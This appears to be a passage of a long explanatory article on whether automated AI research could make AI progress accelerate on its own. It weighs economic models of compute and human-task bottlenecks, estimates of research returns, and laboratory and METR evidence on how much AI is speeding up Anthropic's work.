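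Whitfill and Wu's model includes a term for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If they can predict the result of a full-size run from one a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand useful experiments with the compute needed for one full-size run. The model holds this factor constant. A supporter of Yudkowsky's view can object that a smarter mind would raise it, because an AI with more of the insight he thought EURISKO lacked would need to test fewer possibilities. More intelligence would then change the production function itself, as well as adding to one of its inputs.

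The objection is good, but the factor would have to rise quickly. Suppose thinking is already abundant and σ is below 1, so that research output depends on the number of useful experiments. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, growth accelerates only if each doubling of efficiency also lets researchers shrink their experiments by at least 37 per cent without learning less from them. Yudkowsky's claim about insight again depends on an elasticity, but nobody has measured this one.

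A company could test whether better minds can replace computing power. It could give successive AI systems the same list of proposed changes to a training method and ask them to predict, from small experiments, which ones would help in a full-size run. It would then carry out some of those runs to check. If each generation reached the same accuracy with much smaller experiments, that would show that better minds can replace computing power. If the AIs became better at mathematics and programming but still needed experiments of the same size, chips would remain a bottleneck.

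The existing evidence is less direct. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic compared its models' decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better in 50 per cent of cases, and Claude Mythos Preview did better in 64 per cent in April 2026. Better decisions ought to save experiments, but the comparison does not show how many. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if all researchers were as good as the best one instead of the median one. Their median guess was a factor of six.

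A shortage of chips could limit the value of a better algorithm even after someone has found it. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency counts only until it equals training compute. If training compute is 100, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten, and raising it further adds nothing without more chips. However, developers may have favored algorithms that suit large scales only because they expected to have more chips every year. An AI with a fixed supply of chips would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at its own scale.

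### The tasks that only people can do

People could also slow the loop, just as a necessary algorithm that AI cannot improve would. If AI does nine of ten equally long research tasks almost instantly, the same staff can complete at most ten times as many projects. Economists call this kind of limit, set by the parts of a process that do not improve, the Baumol effect.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates how quickly the human share of research tasks has to shrink for progress to accelerate anyway. In this model, σ describes how well doing more of one research task can make up for doing less of another. If σ is zero and people must do 10 per cent of the tasks, AI can raise research output at most tenfold, as in the example. If σ is 0.5, the limit is a hundredfold, and at Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61 it is about 370-fold.

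Any fixed human share therefore sets a ceiling, but the ceiling rises as the share falls. At 0.61, the human share has to fall by at least 24 per cent each time cumulative research effort doubles, but AI never has to take over the last task. Each doubling of effort must also at least double the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run. Otherwise AI would take on more and more tasks with too little computing power for each.

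Tadepalli estimates the human share from METR's data on task length, assuming that an AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none longer. On this assumption, the human share has been falling by about 60 per cent with each doubling of research effort, much faster than necessary. The number of AI researchers per chip has risen 2.1-fold, just above the doubling the model requires.

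When Tadepalli varied the inputs across the range of published estimates, both conditions held in 49 per cent of cases. Slow automation of human tasks was the only obstacle in 7 per cent of cases, and slow gains in efficiency were the only obstacle in 37 per cent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments.

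Task length may also be a poor guide to which work stays with people. METR's tasks are mostly software work with results that are easy to score. Deciding which idea deserves the next large training run might take an experienced researcher an afternoon, yet it could be harder for AI than a month of programming. If judgements like this make up even 5 per cent of research and AI does not learn to make them, the human share of the work will stop falling while measured task length keeps rising. This makes the favourable result for human tasks less secure.

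Cunningham and Whitfill also discuss data as a possible bottleneck. They write in a note for METR that the evidence for any one of these limits is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### Revenue, chips and ordinary capital

These limits are most severe when the supply of chips is fixed. Over a longer period, a company with better AI earns more and can spend the money on chips and data that improve its AI further. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, analyse how such economic feedback loops combine with technological ones. They find that growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

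Cunningham and colleagues apply this condition to AI. With some of their terms grouped together, it is:

S + y(m + q) > 1

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | Strength of the software loop, in which better AI finds better algorithms with a fixed supply of chips |
| y | Percentage rise in revenue when AI capability rises by 1 per cent |
| m | Percentage rise in capability from 1 per cent more training compute and data |
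| q | Eventual percentage rise in capability from 1 per cent more chips for experiments and AI researchers, through better algorithms |

Suppose S is 0.6, so the software loop alone would fizzle out. If y is also 0.6, m is 0.5 and q is 0.3, revenue adds 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.48. The total is 1.08, and progress accelerates. If revenue responds half as strongly, the total is 0.84 and progress slows down. These numbers are only illustrative, since economists have little direct evidence on how much a given gain in capability adds to output.

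The product of y and m describes the same kind of loop as in Solow's growth model, because revenue buys equipment that raises capability without any improvement in algorithms. In Solow's economy the loop has a strength of only one third. Cunningham and colleagues also take from Solow's model the assumption that investment rises in proportion to output. An AI that is short of chips therefore depends on ordinary capital accumulation, which Yudkowsky's argument had treated as separate from a mind rewriting itself. The rewriting still matters because S is part of the sum, but without reinvested revenue the sum may not exceed 1.

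The economic loop could make an explosion more likely while delaying it. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI automates all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, better chip technology about 65 per cent, and the production of more chips about 80 per cent. These estimates are also informed guesses, but they rate the loops that involve physical equipment as more likely to do so than the software loop.

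They are slower because someone has to raise the money, make the chips and build the data centres. Investors can shorten the first step by paying in advance, and most of the money AI companies spend comes from investors rather than customers. Investors can do less to speed up chip-making and construction. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

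Even so, progress could still be fast. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If experiments were such a strict bottleneck that research output could grow only as fast as this capacity, then with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, algorithmic efficiency would still rise about sixfold every year, though that rate would not increase.

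That pace could last only as long as the growth in chips, which depends mostly on spending. If spending on AI were 1 per cent of an economy's output and tripled every year, it would exceed total output in a little over four years unless the economy also grew much faster. After that, a self-improving AI could get more computing power only as chips became cheaper or better, or as its own work made the rest of the economy grow.

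## How strong the feedback loop is measured to be

The software loop, which needs no extra chips, is the closest thing in the economic models to Yudkowsky's seed AI. Some researchers estimate its strength from how much progress a given amount of software research has produced in the past. Others ask how much more research gets done each time AI improves, which they can study while people still do part of that research.

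### The record of past software research

The returns to research, λ/β, are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The simplest estimate divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If a program's efficiency triples every year while research effort doubles, the ratio is log 3 / log 2, or 1.58.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed this and more elaborate methods in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) and tried them on several kinds of software. For the chess program Stockfish, they estimated the ratio at a little below 1. In a 2025 Forethought report on whether automated research would cause a software explosion, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed such estimates and concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that neither work finds that software progress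 would accelerate without AI feeding back into the research.

For AI itself, Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill, who estimate the ratio for three branches of AI research. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes a ratio below 1.

Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field, which is a rough measure. Suppose efficiency tripled in a year while the number of authors doubled. If much of the progress came from neighbouring fields that were growing faster, so that true effort also tripled, the ratio would be 1 instead of 1.58.

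Developers were also using far more chips every year. Some algorithms, such as the transformer, help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so part of the apparent return to research may come from buying more chips. With a fixed supply of chips, the ratio would be lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, such as better software for using tools. Including these could raise the ratio, and nobody knows which error is larger.

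As in Jones's equation, a ratio above 1 makes growth accelerate only if AI does the research, because each gain in efficiency then adds researchers. With a fixed human staff, growth would slow even at a ratio of 1.9.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated how far this could go in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their forecast depends on how much AI speeds up research when it first takes over the work, on the ratio λ/β, and on how much software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20 per cent that more than ten years of progress would.

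They used "a year of progress" to mean the recent annual gain from better software and more chips combined, so these thresholds are high for software alone. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that software efficiency has been rising about threefold a year and training compute four- to fivefold. At those rates, software would have to advance about seven times as fast as usual to deliver three years of progress in one, and about 24 times as fast to deliver ten.

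### The three-term condition

All of those forecasts assume full automation. Cunningham and colleagues use a condition that also applies while people still do part of the research. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product of three terms is above 1.

| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | How much efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises | About 1 |
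| Response of research to capability | How much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable | Almost no direct evidence |
| Response of capability to efficiency | How much more capable AI becomes when efficiency rises | About 6.5 |

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the returns to research, again λ/β, at 1 because training efficiency, research staff and computing power for experiments have all roughly tripled each year.

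The 6.5 depends on the capability scale they use, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by a roughly constant number of points each time training compute doubles. A value of 6.5 corresponds to about 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect, since either change lets developers train as though they had twice as many chips.

These values roughly reproduce the recent trend. Tripling efficiency should add about 7 points a year and the growth in training compute about 10, for a total of 17, compared with the 14 or 15 that Epoch AI has measured.

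If the other two terms are 1 and 6.5, the response of research to capability has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per index point, to pass the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from Anthropic's recent history. When the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that they worked more slowly with it. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 2026, Anthropic's staff said that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point. At 15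 per cent per point, the staff would have become about nine times as productive.

With 9 per cent, the product of the three terms is about 0.6. A gain of one index point then leads to more research and better algorithms, which add another 0.6 of a point. That adds another 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 points including the first. The loop amplifies progress considerably, but each round is smaller than the last. If the product were 1, every round would add another full point.

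### How easily the answer changes

In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call this calibration "very loose". The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Gain needed per index point | Estimated gain per index point |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 15% | 9% |
| AI really made staff twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year | 23% | 9% |
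| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| The whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points | 15% | 19% |

The loop is past the threshold in the last two rows. The assumption of tenfold growth in efficiency comes from one of three estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, and it covers every stage of training. The other two estimates are threefold and 3.5-fold. But tenfold growth should by itself have added 15 points a year to the index, and growth in training compute would have brought the total to 25. Epoch measured far less, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

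The last row is more worrying. Cunningham and colleagues think the response of research to capability has been rising, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If so, an average over 16 points understates the effect of the latest point, and the current value could be above 15 per cent even if the average is 9 per cent.

There is also substantial evidence for a weaker loop. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and research depends on experiments as well as their own work. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would mean lower returns and a higher threshold.

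Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the response of research without asking staff how productive they feel. If a company spends its money well, a 1 per cent increase in an input adds 1 per cent multiplied by that input's share of the research budget to total research effort. By an older estimate they cite, one more index point has about the same effect as running 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. If running AI researchers takes up a tenth of the budget, one point adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. Reaching the threshold of 15 per cent would require a share of at least half. Knowing the share would help settle the matter, but companies don't publish it, and OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests that it is changing quickly.

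AI agents that do research alone also seem to run out of ideas fairly soon. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Each 1 per cent of extra speed costs roughly $2,500 in human contributors' time. The agents' first improvements were cheap, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. This suggests that more copies of those agents would have added little, though the evidence comes from a single kind of task with a clear score.

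### Faster AI research without a faster economy

A loop above the threshold might speed up only AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from *broad* ones, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities have to improve for the software loop to continue.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the second 9 and the third a little under 7, so AI research is accelerating. Suppose also that these doublings raise broad capability by 3 points, then 2, then 1.3, because the data needed for other kinds of work are scarce. Growth in broad capability then slows even as research speeds up, from 0.25 points a month during the first doubling to 0.22 during the second and 0.20 during the third.

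This could happen because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster, and computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems. There is no similarly quick way to check whether someone has managed a hospital well or correctly judged which scientific question matters. Cunningham and colleagues expect that a narrow acceleration would also reach mathematics and much of programming, and so would still have some economic effect. It could also become broad if a system built to raise test scores discovered, say, a way to learn from far fewer examples.

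The economic data are consistent with a gap between the two. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. But new technology usually takes years to spread, so a delay would look much the same as a lasting gap.

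In his argument, Good assumed a machine better than people at every intellectual activity. If AI accelerated mainly in its ability to do AI research, it would meet the economists' condition without becoming that machine. This would also weaken the economic loop, because customers would have less reason to pay for the improved AI.

### Figures from the laboratories

Most evidence on automated AI research comes from the companies doing it. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, says in its report *When AI Builds AI* that this evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" and is insufficient for forecasting.

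The best-known figure is AI's share of new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

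AI's share of the code is an even weaker measure of productivity. If typing code takes 30 per cent of an engineer's week and AI takes over all of it, AI's share is 100 per cent but the engineer gets only 43 per cent more done. AI also makes it easy to produce code of little value. For that reason, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in October 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code.

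Cunningham and colleagues took their fourfold gain from a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff. The median answer was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Even if the answer were accurate, it would not mean that AI progressed four times as fast, because experiments would not have sped up as much.

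How much faster progress would be is in dispute. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take a gain in staff productivity about ten times larger than the one it had seen. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough. These positions imply very different views of how badly a shortage of experiments holds research back, a quantity Whitfill and Wu could not pin down.

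Anthropic also tests its models on research tasks. In one, a model has to make the code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. One would expect AI to improve first on narrow, easily checked tasks like this one.

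Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher was about to go off course and asked whether the model would have chosen a better next step. Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds that the model makes better research decisions than people, because the test leaves out all the moments when the researcher chose well. It does show that newer models do better than older ones.

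By September, Anthropic had a broader measure, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, that share rose from about 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic describes this as work that Claude "leads", and used its own models to rate it. Even if the rating is right, the share of work AI did doesn't measure how much it sped up progress. If AI did its 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work as a whole would go only 35 per cent faster.

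OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. More than half of its agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. The milestone is defined by what a system can do, so a company could reach it without its overall progress speeding up.

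That same month, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the pace had not kept increasing. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The Epoch index had risen at a steady rate since the 2024 speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic, in the public version of its August report, also put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold.

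### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The newest evidence points to a further acceleration. METR staff spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

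Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did earlier, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In its overall judgement, METR compares the new pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had already sped up by then, apparently because of models that reason at length before answering, so the doubling comes on top of that earlier speed-up.

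Naam could not have seen much of this in public data. METR had scores for three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Mythos, followed by the old rate of progress. The unreleased models' scores rule that out, at least for Anthropic.

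The estimate is sensitive to how METR did the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different choices, and only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

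Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact METR's text, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

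METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but it is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. In the earlier calculation, chips contributed about 10 of the 17 index points a year and better algorithms the other 7. If the total rose 1.9-fold to 32 and chips still contributed 10, algorithms contributed 22, about three times as much as before. This estimate is rough because it applies industry averages to one company's index.

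Anthropic has since changed its own position. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold for dramatic acceleration in the company's safety policy. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. In a filing of 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and on the models it expects to build, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

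The pace of progress can double without being self-sustaining. Suppose AI quadruples research effort once and then stops improving research. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, the pace first doubles, then returns to its old level once efficiency has grown about 2.4-fold, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. An observer who measured the pace soon after the jump would see the same doubling that METR saw. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, wrote that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds depends on the strength of the loop, which a single measurement of the pace is not enough to determine.

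The best clue to that strength is again what employees say. Those with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. At 15 per cent per index point, productivity doubles in about five points, so the answers imply a loop above the threshold only if the internal model is less than five points ahead of Mythos 5.

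An index that rises by 15 to 30 points a year takes two to four months to rise by five, so the answers put the loop close to the threshold. The true value is probably lower, since the answers came from informal polls and describe people's own work rather than all of research. But the gap is now too small to tell which side of the threshold the loop is on, whereas the comparison in September was between 9 per cent and 15.
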